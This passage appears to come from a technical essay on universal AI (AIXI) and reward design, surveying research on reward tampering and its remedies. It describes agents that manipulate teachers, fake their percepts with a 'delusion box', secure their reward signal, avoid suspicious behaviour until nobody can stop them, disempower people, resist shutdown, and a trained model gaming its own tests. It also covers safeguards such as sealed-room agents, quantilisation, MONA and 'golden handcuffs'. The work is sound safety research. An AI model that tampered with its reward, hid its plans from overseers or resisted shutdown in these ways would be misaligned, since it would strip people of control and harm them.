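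Catt treats learning agents separately because they have to use past rewards. He proves that an agent with a universal mixture of binary-reward environments can still learn to predict its environment, and concludes that the choice of rewards does not affect performance in the limit. But learning from binary rewards can take much longer. If two routes always earn grades of 0.5 and 0.6, the robot can tell them apart after one trip on each. With random binary rewards that have the same averages, it would need about 200 trips on each before the difference in average reward was typically twice its statistical error.

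Catt also considers sending a graded reward as a binary number, one digit per cycle. The agent adds up its rewards, so it would count 100 as 1 and 011 as 2, although 100 is 4 in binary and 011 is 3. The totals come out in the right order only if each digit counts half as much as the one before it.

Teachers often decide the reward by a pass mark instead of by chance, and this can lose information permanently. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to draw boxes around objects in photographs. One model's reward was the overlap between its box and the correct one. Others, trained with a method for binary rewards, received a 1 if the overlap was above a pass mark of 0.5 or 0.75. With either pass mark, a box with an overlap of 0.76 earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one. All the models did about equally well when the test required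 an overlap of 0.5. On tests stricter than their own pass mark, the models with binary rewards fell behind, and more attempts per photograph did not help.

A binary reward also does not distinguish between correct answers. In Hutter's original version of the 18 objects, the agent names a property, so "small" and "green" can both be correct for the same object. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent that always gives one correct answer earns the same reward as an agent that varies its correct answers. A teacher who wanted variety would have to make the reward depend on it.

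### When rewards are sparse, late or inconsistent

Suppose the teacher waits until the agent has named all 18 objects and sends a 1 only if every name is correct. There are 2¹⁰⁸ possible lists of names, so the agent would need to try about 1.6 × 10³² lists on average. The goal is no more complex than before, and 18 examples would still teach it. If the teacher instead sends the number of correct names, the agent can change one name at a time and see whether the number changes. It then needs fewer than 600 lists on average.

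The agent also learns from a long series of zeros, though perhaps not what the teacher meant. Suppose the agent at first considers it equally likely that one of the 64 names earns a reward and that none does. After 60 failures, it is about 94% certain that none does. If each further try means giving up some other reward, such as what a trip elsewhere could have earned, AIXI may reasonably stop before trying the correct name.

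*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a delayed reward shows how well things went but leaves the agent to work out which of its actions earned it. Suppose the firm rewards the parcel robot once each evening, and the robot has always delivered its parcels and returned to the depot by six. The reward might be for the deliveries, for being on time, or just for the end of the day. All three rules fit the history, and AIXI gives most weight to the one with the shortest program, which may well be the end-of-day rule. AIXI can find out which rule is right only by behaving differently on some days.

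Rewarding individual steps makes the goal easier to teach, but the teacher then has to know which steps are good. Hutter points out that with a chess reward based on counting pieces, an agent that looks only one move ahead would still play very badly. A far-sighted agent would collect pieces even when a sacrifice would win the game.

Inconsistent rewards do less harm if the errors are random. Hutter expects the agent to cope with people's errors, which he treats as noise in a world whose rules are still fairly simple. If the teacher of the 18 names presses the wrong button 10% of the time, each reward conveys at most 0.53 bits, so the minimum rises from 108 cycles to about 200. The correct name still earns the most reward on average, and AIXI can learn it.

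Systematic errors have a different effect. If the teacher always confuses two objects, AIXI learns to give them the wrong names, because those names earn the reward. If one supervisor rewards speed and another rewards quiet driving, AIXI learns to recognise who is on duty. If it cannot tell, it chooses the behaviour with the highest average reward, so the supervisor who works more shifts has more influence. A person in the robot's place might ask the firm which supervisor is right, but AIXI would ask only if it expected the answer to bring more reward.

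AIXI can treat any computable pattern of rewards as a consistent rule, though possibly a long one. Its formula contains no term for the intended goal, so it cannot check a reward against that goal and conclude that the reward was a mistake. It learns to predict whatever produces the rewards, including the teacher's blind spots and the button the teacher presses.

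## How an agent can come to pursue the signal instead of the goal

Once AIXI can predict when its teacher will press the reward button, it can compare different ways of getting it pressed. The parcel robot could deliver parcels considerately, but it may also be able to flatter the teacher, and it might even find a way to press the button itself. AIXI ranks these plans only by the reward they are likely to bring.

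In a short passage near the end of his 2003 paper, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might threaten or psychologically manipulate their human teachers to get more reward. He considered this a general social problem that successful AI would cause, not a fault of AIXI, since anything more intelligent than people could manipulate them.

Hutter was less worried that AIXI would interfere directly with its reward input. It might try this if there were no people to manipulate, for example if its reward served to keep it alive. But he thought it would probably avoid doing so, because the interference was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

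This reason is weaker than it looks, because AIXI's formula has no term for survival. AIXI values staying in operation only because an agent that has stopped receives no more reward. A robot that sets its own reward to 1 loses that reward once its battery runs down, but if it keeps charging the battery, it does at least as well in every cycle as a robot that earns its reward as intended.

Hutter later co-wrote a paper that makes the opposite prediction, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). The paper points out that one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to believe it. If AIXI could then take over the world and control the key for the rest of its lifetime, it would.

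### The delusion box

Researchers call this kind of interference wireheading or reward tampering. It differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward, as the marathon runner did when she slowed down to collect more bonuses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives another example of a badly chosen reward, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles learns to turn in circles. A better rule for calculating the reward could fix that, but no rule helps if the agent can replace the result before it arrives.

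Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases in which an agent exploits a faulty objective are harmless, and that designers can typically correct the objective. But they argue that when an agent is sufficiently capable, pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe.

Ring and Orseau use an imaginary device, the delusion box, to model tampering. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, and every percept passes through it. In each cycle, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a small program that the box applies to the next percept. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs whatever the agent likes. The agent does not know about the box at the start, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has since explored enough to consider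 the box likely to exist. They then compare four agents that differ mainly in what they maximise.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is an example, programs the box to report a reward of 1 in every cycle. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. With rewards between 0 and 1, Ring and Orseau compare two bounds on the average reward per cycle:

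```
using the box:      more than  P · 1
not using the box:  less than  P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1
```

Using the box has the higher expected reward when P, the probability that the box exists, is more than 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward the agent expects. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. The comparison favours honesty because it assumes that, if there is no box, the honest agent gets full reward and the other agent gets nothing. A real agent might therefore start using the box at a much lower probability.

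Removing the reward signal does not prevent tampering if the goal still depends on what the agent sees. The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. Its designers give it a goal that it can achieve once, and the value of achieving it halves with each cycle of delay. But the goal is a condition on the agent's observations, which the agent can fake. Suppose the goal is to see a parcel at the right door, which takes 11 cycles to achieve honestly, while the box can show the agent that picture after one. Using the box is then the better choice if the agent thinks it has more than a 1/1,024 chance of working.

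The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. It makes fewer errors learning that some kind of delusion box exists than learning exactly how its environment works. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, so it no longer has to predict the real world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, giving more weight to the more probable ones. It wrote the box's program itself, so it learns nothing about the world from the output and gains little from using the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows the true environment, will not consistently use the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

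They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. But such an agent would not pursue most of the goals people might have for an AI. For example, a knowledge-seeking parcel robot might open the parcels to learn what is inside.

The reward-seeking agent can use the box without going blind. It can change its reward and leave the camera image alone, whereas the other two agents that use the box have to replace what they see to fake their success. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user who can still reason and receive information from the world.

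In a second version of the model, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only alternative to the original agent is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always receives a reward of 0. The original agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 in every cycle, as long as its code stays intact. Maximising reward therefore requires the same behaviour as maximising survival. The agent tampers and acts to survive so that it can continue tampering, whereas Hutter had expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from tampering.

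Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't fully prove all of them. For example, the equivalence with survival covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they only consider it reasonable to expect the same of an agent that is still learning.

### A chess player that can reach its own score

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. This reward makes a moderately intelligent agent try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

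Everitt and Hutter separate the reward that the judge sends from the reward that the agent receives. The two are equal unless the agent has altered its sensor. For an agent that takes one action, a, which leads to a state s, they compare two ways of calculating the value of that action:

```
reward agent:   V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r
utility agent:  V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)
```

Here B gives the agent's probabilities, r is the reward it receives, and u is a utility function that scores the state itself. If each agent expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest, honest play is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to both. Altering the sensor raises the value to 1 for the reward agent, even if it then loses every game. The utility agent gains nothing, because altering the sensor doesn't move the pieces. But someone has to write u, which the reward signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

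### Two explanations of the same rewards

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already has good reason to believe in the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask what an agent can learn about its goal from observations alone, and conclude that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to.

The main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number on the box is always right, so the example sets aside the problem of choosing a good reward. After some time, the agent can explain its rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera films. Both explanations fit all the past rewards because the two numbers have always been the same.

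The agent can tell the explanations apart by holding a piece of paper between the box and the camera, with a different number written on it. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the first explanation. No experiment can refute the second in this way, because the reward always arrives through the camera. For the parcel robot, the first explanation is that reward follows considerate deliveries, and the second is that reward follows whatever signal reaches the robot's receiver.

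Michael Cohen, the lead author, discusses the argument's six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The first four assumptions support the conclusion that the agent would run the experiment and then tamper, and the last two support the conclusion that this would be a disaster for people.

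| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Cohen's reason | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It thinks of possible explanations for its reward at least as well as a person would | To outperform a therapist, an agent has to guess the causes of a patient's depression at least as well | Narrow tasks that an agent can do without working out its goal as it goes |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts accordingly | Acting very competently without doing so is hard | Agents that designers make pessimistic or tie closely to human behaviour |
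| 3. It has no strong bias against the signal explanation | An agent that works among cameras and computers has to model them anyway | A chess program that has only ever seen chess boards |
| 4. It can test the two explanations cheaply | A brilliant agent can usually find a cheap experiment | Agents with short horizons, or agents that have stopped learning |
| 5. It can probably gain control of its reward, unless a theoretical argument rules this out | A wide choice of actions offers many routes | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
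| 6. It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | This is close to what "more advanced" means | A world in which AI never becomes that capable |

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction, since it considers every computable explanation and explores when it expects the information to pay off.

### When the test pays

Suppose the parcel robot has 1,000 cycles left and usually earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle. It sees a 10% chance that controlling the signal would raise its reward to 1 in every cycle. To find out, it has to spend ten cycles without any reward. If the attempt fails, it goes back to its usual work. The expected totals are:

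```
never test:  1,000 × 0.5                    = 500
test first:  990 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5)    = 544.5
```

The robot therefore runs the test, even though it is 90% sure that it will gain nothing. The same calculation led it to try the shortcut. Changing any one of the numbers far enough, however, reverses the result.

| Situation | Never test | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 544.5 |
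| 50 cycles left instead of 1,000 | 25 | 22 |
| A chance of 0.5% instead of 10% | 500 | 497.5 |
| A test that takes 100 cycles instead of ten | 500 | 495 |
| A usual reward of 0.99 instead of 0.5 | 990 | 981.1 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the test is worthwhile if more than 110 cycles remain, if the chance is more than about 1%, or if the test takes at most 90 cycles. An agent that already receives almost the maximum reward has little to gain from tampering, unless the small gain per cycle can add up over a very long time.

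In the interview, a host objected that the argument seems to apply only to an agent that adds up its rewards over all time. Cohen agreed that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. Geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, for example, reduces the value of never testing to 10 and of testing first to about 6.6. Cohen answered that many developers will want agents that plan for the long term. This prediction about developers seems likely to be right, but some designs that keep the reward signal deliberately limit the agent's horizon.

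*The bias against the signal explanation.* In AIXI, the chance the robot gives the signal explanation depends on program length. If only the two explanations were left, the signal explanation could be at most six bits longer than its rival and still have a chance of just over 1%. Each doubling of the horizon raises this limit by about one bit, so with a million cycles left it is 16 bits.

A chess program that has seen only chess boards is far beyond such limits, because to consider the signal explanation it would need a description of a planet with a computer that simulates chess games and stores the results. Cohen accepts that such an agent would probably never run the test. Such narrow programs can also be very useful. He mentions AlphaFold, which works on problems in a small artificial world that people chose because the solutions matter outside it. But he expects a very advanced agent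 to be better than people at finding such problems, so operators with goals in the real world would have little reason to confine it to one.

Another host suggested teaching the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that the signal explanation can be adjusted to fit the correction. If the operators press a button to mark a reward as wrong, the explanation becomes that reward equals the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. This is slightly longer than the original explanation, and Cohen would like someone to study whether many such corrections could make it too complicated for the agent to consider.

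He also argues that an agent that dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be dogmatic in general, and therefore less capable. That may be true of trained agents, but it does not follow from the theory of AIXI. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps AIXI in the depot without worsening its predictions there. In principle, a similar prior could make AIXI expect zero reward only if it tampers. The designer would first have to define tampering in terms of the agent's actions and percepts, which may be as hard as defining the goal.

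*The risk of testing.* A host proposed making the wiring tamper-proof and shielding it from outside signals. Cohen doubts that operators could block every easy experiment open to an agent more capable than they are. But the agent also has to consider the risk that someone will notice. In the example above, if the firm would permanently switch off the robot when it caught the robot testing, a risk of just over 8% would make the test a bad choice. This gives the robot a reason to behave, but it also encourages the robot to look for a test that nobody will notice.

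Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument. They say that training uses reward to select an agent's behaviour, and that the agent need not want the reward itself, just as most people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. This objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, but it may apply to agents that people train.

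Cohen replies in his essay with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, it has to watch the score, form guesses about what raises it, and act on them, which he considers the same as deliberately maximising reward. He also thinks that many human desires are innate and did not come from reinforcement learning.

The reply shows that a capable agent must sometimes use its reward as evidence of what to do, but it is less convincing as an argument that the agent would tamper with that evidence. A person can learn the rules of a game by watching the scoreboard without wanting to change the score by hand. Experiments on trained models can help settle whether they only learn from their reward or would also tamper with it.

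### From a controlled signal to a disaster

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains why Cohen and his co-authors expect an agent that tampers with its reward to endanger people as well. An agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smile might glue a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It would then have an incentive to stop anyone from removing the photograph.

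The agent would also never be finished, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera a little better. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter write that people would then have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of a defence against comets. The agent would build one even if it only reduced the risk of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million, because its objective includes no penalty for using energy.

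Securing the signal against interference requires a much longer horizon than the test does. Suppose the robot controls its signal, has 990 cycles left, and would need to spend 500 of them without reward to make itself safe from all interference. It would then collect reward for 490 cycles instead of 990. This would be worthwhile only if the robot otherwise expected to lose more than half of its remaining reward to people who wanted to stop it. An agent with a moderate horizon might therefore tamper with its reward without trying to take over anything.

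One of the hosts asked why an agent that could build a comet defence would not simply rewrite its own memory to show the maximum reward. Cohen answered that the agent would then expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would also have to disempower them. For the same reason, he expects a far-sighted agent to avoid suspicious behaviour until nobody can stop it.

The hosts also asked whether several equally capable agents might keep each other in check. Cohen thinks the agents would find it easier to cooperate, because the same defences could protect all their reward signals and only people would lose. He also thinks that even an agent whose goal was to thwart another would not provide lasting safety, because one of the two would eventually gain an advantage.

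In his essay, Cohen estimates at least a 39% chance that such a catastrophe ever happens if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. He assigns a combined 48% to the ways governments or other groups might prevent dangerous agents, 3% to the possibility that almost nobody would build one carelessly, and 10% to the possibility that every such agent would violate at least one of the six assumptions. He describes these figures as deliberately optimistic, and he adds them as if the possibilities were mutually exclusive. They are personal judgements, mostly about politics and developers, and do not follow from the formal argument.

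## Keeping the reward signal while limiting what the agent does for it

A firm can train a robot with rewards without letting it pursue every reward it could get. The firm can design the robot to treat some rewards as possibly false, to care only about rewards that arrive too soon for tampering to be worthwhile, or to avoid anything it has never done before. Researchers have formalized these ideas. The robot still gets its goal from the reward, so nobody has to write down a utility function, but the designer has to specify something else instead.

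### True and observed rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives every state two rewards. The true reward reflects what the designers want, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. This setup is called a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*.

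In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. The model also covers badly chosen rewards, such as the score in a boat-racing game that led a program to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets and losing every race. In both cases the error is systematic, so it doesn't average out.

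Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment and the true rewards. They prove that if the true rewards and the corruption function could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For any environment, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, while the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per cycle. For example, if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, the cake rewards might be the false ones.

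The designer therefore has to make some assumption about where false rewards can occur. Everitt and colleagues assume a set of safe states, such as the laboratory, where rewards are always correct, and an upper limit, q, on the number of corrupt states elsewhere. They also consider the assumption that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, but all their examples violate it.

An agent could treat observed rewards only as evidence and maximise the true reward it expects. This can fail almost as badly as possible, even when only two states are corrupt and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. After visiting every state, the agent prefers one particular value of the observed reward. If a corrupt state shows that value, the agent stays there for good. With 100 risky states, it can lose 0.99 per cycle out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the agent learns about each state's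 reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence from other states that an observed reward is too high.

### Reports from other places

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which tells the agent about the rewards of states it is not currently in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. Suppose the robot knows that at most one room corrupts the reports it receives there. In the kitchen and the hall it hears that showering is worth 0, and in the shower it hears 1. If the true value were 1, both the kitchen and the hall would be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the true value is 0 and the shower is the corrupt room.

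In general, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can get a report from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. The agent's average loss per cycle then approaches zero. The proof also assumes that there are no traps, meaning the agent can always get from any state to any other.

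Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations given in the laboratory could meet this condition, as could stories that convey what people value. But a majority vote only corrects errors that depend on where the agent is, so it would not correct a teacher's misjudgment of showering, which stays the same in every room.

The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and cannot change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues leave Ring and Orseau's delusion box as an open problem. An agent that carries such a box can falsify its reports everywhere, so the limit on the number of corrupt states is hardest to justify for the agents most capable of tampering.

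### Choosing at random among good states

An agent that receives only ordinary rewards can still protect itself by not aiming for the highest one. A *quantilising* agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor, first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and good states are common enough that, for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass it. The best threshold is 1 − √(1/1,000), or about 0.968. At least 32 states pass it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. An agent that maximises observed reward may go straight to the corrupt state and get no true reward.

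Randomness helps because false rewards tend to be in the states that a maximising agent prefers. It would not help if they were scattered at random. Occasional random actions don't give the same protection, since most of the available actions may lead to the corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table compares the average true reward of quantilising agents with that of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, over 100 runs of a million cycles each.

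| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better when there were several goal tiles, though their results varied widely between runs. With only one goal tile, the agent using a threshold of 0.8, which the theory recommends for 25 states, did hardly better than Q-learning. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that good states are common.

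The designer therefore has to know roughly how many good states there are for each corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to be comparatively rare among an agent's high-reward strategies, because it may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. That seems plausible for a simple robot, but a more capable agent might find thousands of ways to set its own reward to the maximum, and choosing at random among high-reward strategies would then not protect against tampering.

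### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the motive for seizing control of the reward. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room and works in short episodes:

1. A human operator enters the room and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
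3. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward of the current episode only.
4. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining rewards are 0.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then it has received all the rewards it is designed to maximize, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them.

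In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions, so BoMAI avoids the kind of exploration that could lead it into a trap. The probability of a mentor episode is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it. This probability falls towards zero because BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They expect it to far exceed the mentor's, but this is speculation.

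The room alone does not make BoMAI safe, because a computer stores the rewards in memory that somebody could alter later. BoMAI might model its reward as whatever the memory finally contains, and persuade the operator to start something outside the room that will change the memory. This explanation fits all past rewards as well as the intended one does, as with the magic box and its camera.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. BoMAI's models of the world are programs that have limited memory for predicting what happens during an episode and unlimited memory for computing what happens between episodes. Each extra cell of the limited memory multiplies a program's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs little of this memory. A program in which the rewards depend on the operator's later actions has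 to work out those actions before it can output the rewards. If that takes five more cells and β is 0.1, its weight is 100,000 times lower. BoMAI plans with the most probable program, so the others have no influence on its actions.

A program is *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on anything BoMAI causes outside the room during that episode. The safety theorem shows that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign programs approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate program that isn't benign needs more of the limited memory than the true model does.

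There is little evidence for the assumption about memory. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues present a preliminary comparison of neural networks that succeeded in ten simulated environments, using network width as a measure of memory. The widths ranged from 8 to 128 units for environments with 2 to 11 state variables, and were 400 and 1,600 for two environments with 24. Those two are an easier and a harder version of the same walking task, so width partly reflects the task's difficulty as well as the number of state variables.

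The designers have to specify the room, the length of an episode and the penalty on memory, but not a full goal or a list of things BoMAI must not do outside the room. However, the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular episode before the limit and puts no bound on how long the dangerous period could last. A stricter memory penalty might even prolong that period, because it also lowers the weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn that an open door ends its rewards, and that it will do so well before it has learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

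BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can adjust the procedure. For example, they could ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, or put two agents in the room to debate each other. This seems too optimistic if the answer is a large-scale plan, because BoMAI is indifferent to side effects outside the room, and people may discover them only after carrying out the plan.

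BoMAI could also threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

Developers can limit an agent's horizon without a sealed room. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a training method for language models called MONA, which does not credit a step with later rewards. Instead, an evaluator judges how promising each step looks for the future, without checking its actual consequences. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it wrote good tests and did better on tests it had not written, though its training reward was lower. It still sometimes cheated within a single step by writing a program with a special case for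 each test. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that MONA guarantees safety.

### An agent with something to lose

A parcel robot can't do its job in a sealed room. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a variant of AIXI that can work outside one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. The agent also has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted programs.

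Suppose the robot has never driven onto a railway line. One program that fits its history predicts normal rewards until it does so and −L forever afterwards. The robot cannot refute this program while it stays off the railway. If it gives the program a probability of 1/1,000 and L is 1,999, the expected value of driving onto the line is at most:

```
0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,999 = −1
```

The robot can earn at most 1 by doing anything else, so it has little to gain from the railway and a lot to lose, and it chooses another action. If it predicts a value of −1 or lower for every action, a mentor chooses the next one.

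Leike and Hutter used a similar threat of hell to show how a bad prior can keep AIXI in the depot. Ebtekar and Cohen use such a threat to keep the agent safe, and rely on the mentors to lead it past empty threats. In cycle t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly gets longer. With a discount of γ = 0.9, these periods take up nearly a fifth of the agent's time around the millionth cycle and about 3% around the billionth.

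Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history. K(E) is the length of the shortest such program, and C is a constant that does not depend on the event. The agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor has done so, provided that:

```
L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)
```

If L is 100 times this minimum, the agent cannot trigger E until E has happened at least nine times. The designer doesn't have to list the events in advance. They include tampering with the reward, if a short enough program can recognise it.

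Their other theorem compares the agent, in each cycle, with the best mentor starting from the same position, excluding mentors the agent almost never consults. The agent's regret grows more slowly than time. More precisely, the number of cycles in which it trails that mentor by more than a fixed margin grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of cycles so far. Ignoring constants, that is 1% of the first million cycles and 0.1% of the first billion. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent hands control to a mentor because of low predicted values only a finite number of times on average.

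The constants matter, however, because one theorem requires a large L, while the other's bound weakens as L grows. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L has to be about a million. The bound on the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls contains the term 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum is at most T, and with this L the bound is informative only after more than 10³⁸ cycles. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will be needed to find out whether a practical compromise exists.

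The designer has to choose L and find mentors who never cause a disaster. A mentor has to know a safe action in each situation but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action. Knowing a safe action may still be hard, because a mentor can take over in a situation that the agent's earlier actions created.

The theorem does not protect against a disaster that only a long program could recognise, or one that leaves no trace in the agent's percepts and actions. It also applies equally to good and bad novelty. If curing a disease would be a simple, recognisable event that no mentor can bring about, a large enough L prevents the agent from doing it too. Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

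## Stating or learning the goal without a reward signal

An agent in a sealed room or with golden handcuffs still maximises reward, and its designers try to make tampering pointless or too risky. Other designs have no reward signal. Their designers either write the goal into the agent as a utility function or give the agent a rule for inferring the goal from what it observes. Both approaches require the designers to specify something, though it may not look like a goal.

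### Scoring whole histories

In 2011 Daniel Dewey objected that a reward-seeking agent ignores most of what it knows when it evaluates a possible future. If the parcel robot drives to the firm's office and presses the reward button itself, its history records this, but the day still scores as well as a day spent delivering parcels.

Dewey proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function U that scores the complete history, including the actions. The rest of the AIXI formula can stay the same:

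```
reward-seeking agent:    value = Σ P(h) · (r₁ + … + rₘ)
                                 h
history-scoring agent:   value = Σ P(h) · U(h)
                                 h
```

Here h runs over the complete histories that a policy might produce, and P(h) is the probability of each.

Because U can depend on actions, the designer can give a score of 0 to every history in which the robot presses the button. But the designer then has to anticipate every other way of cheating, such as persuading a customer to press the button, because an agent that searches for the highest-scoring history will exploit any that the designer misses. The designer also has to write a function that recognises a considerate delivery in a long series of images and wheel commands, which is the work that the reward signal was meant to spare designers.

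### Goals that have no best policy

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter examine which utility functions can replace a sum of rewards when AIXI may run forever. They prove that a best policy exists whenever the utility function is *continuous*. Roughly, this means that after enough of a history has passed, later events can change its utility by only a tiny amount. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 cycles adds at most about 0.0002.

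Their example of what can go wrong is an agent that may act at any time t for a utility of 1 − 1/t. Like the agent with a moving horizon that never collected its rising reward, this agent can always get more by waiting another cycle, but gets nothing if it waits forever. The utility function is not continuous, because even after a million cycles of waiting the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1. If each cycle also multiplies the utility by 0.98, the function becomes continuous, because almost nothing is left to gain after a long wait. The agent then does best to act in cycle 8, for a utility of about 0.74.

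Continuity guarantees a best policy, but some discontinuous goals have one too. Suppose the utility is 1 if the robot never drives onto a railway line and 0 if it ever does. This is not continuous, because a robot that has kept off the line for a century can still drive onto it and get 0, but staying in the depot is optimal if the depot is safe. To get the theorem's guarantee, the designer could give less weight to later accidents, though the firm might find that hard to justify. The designer could also fix the robot's lifetime, which makes every utility function continuous.

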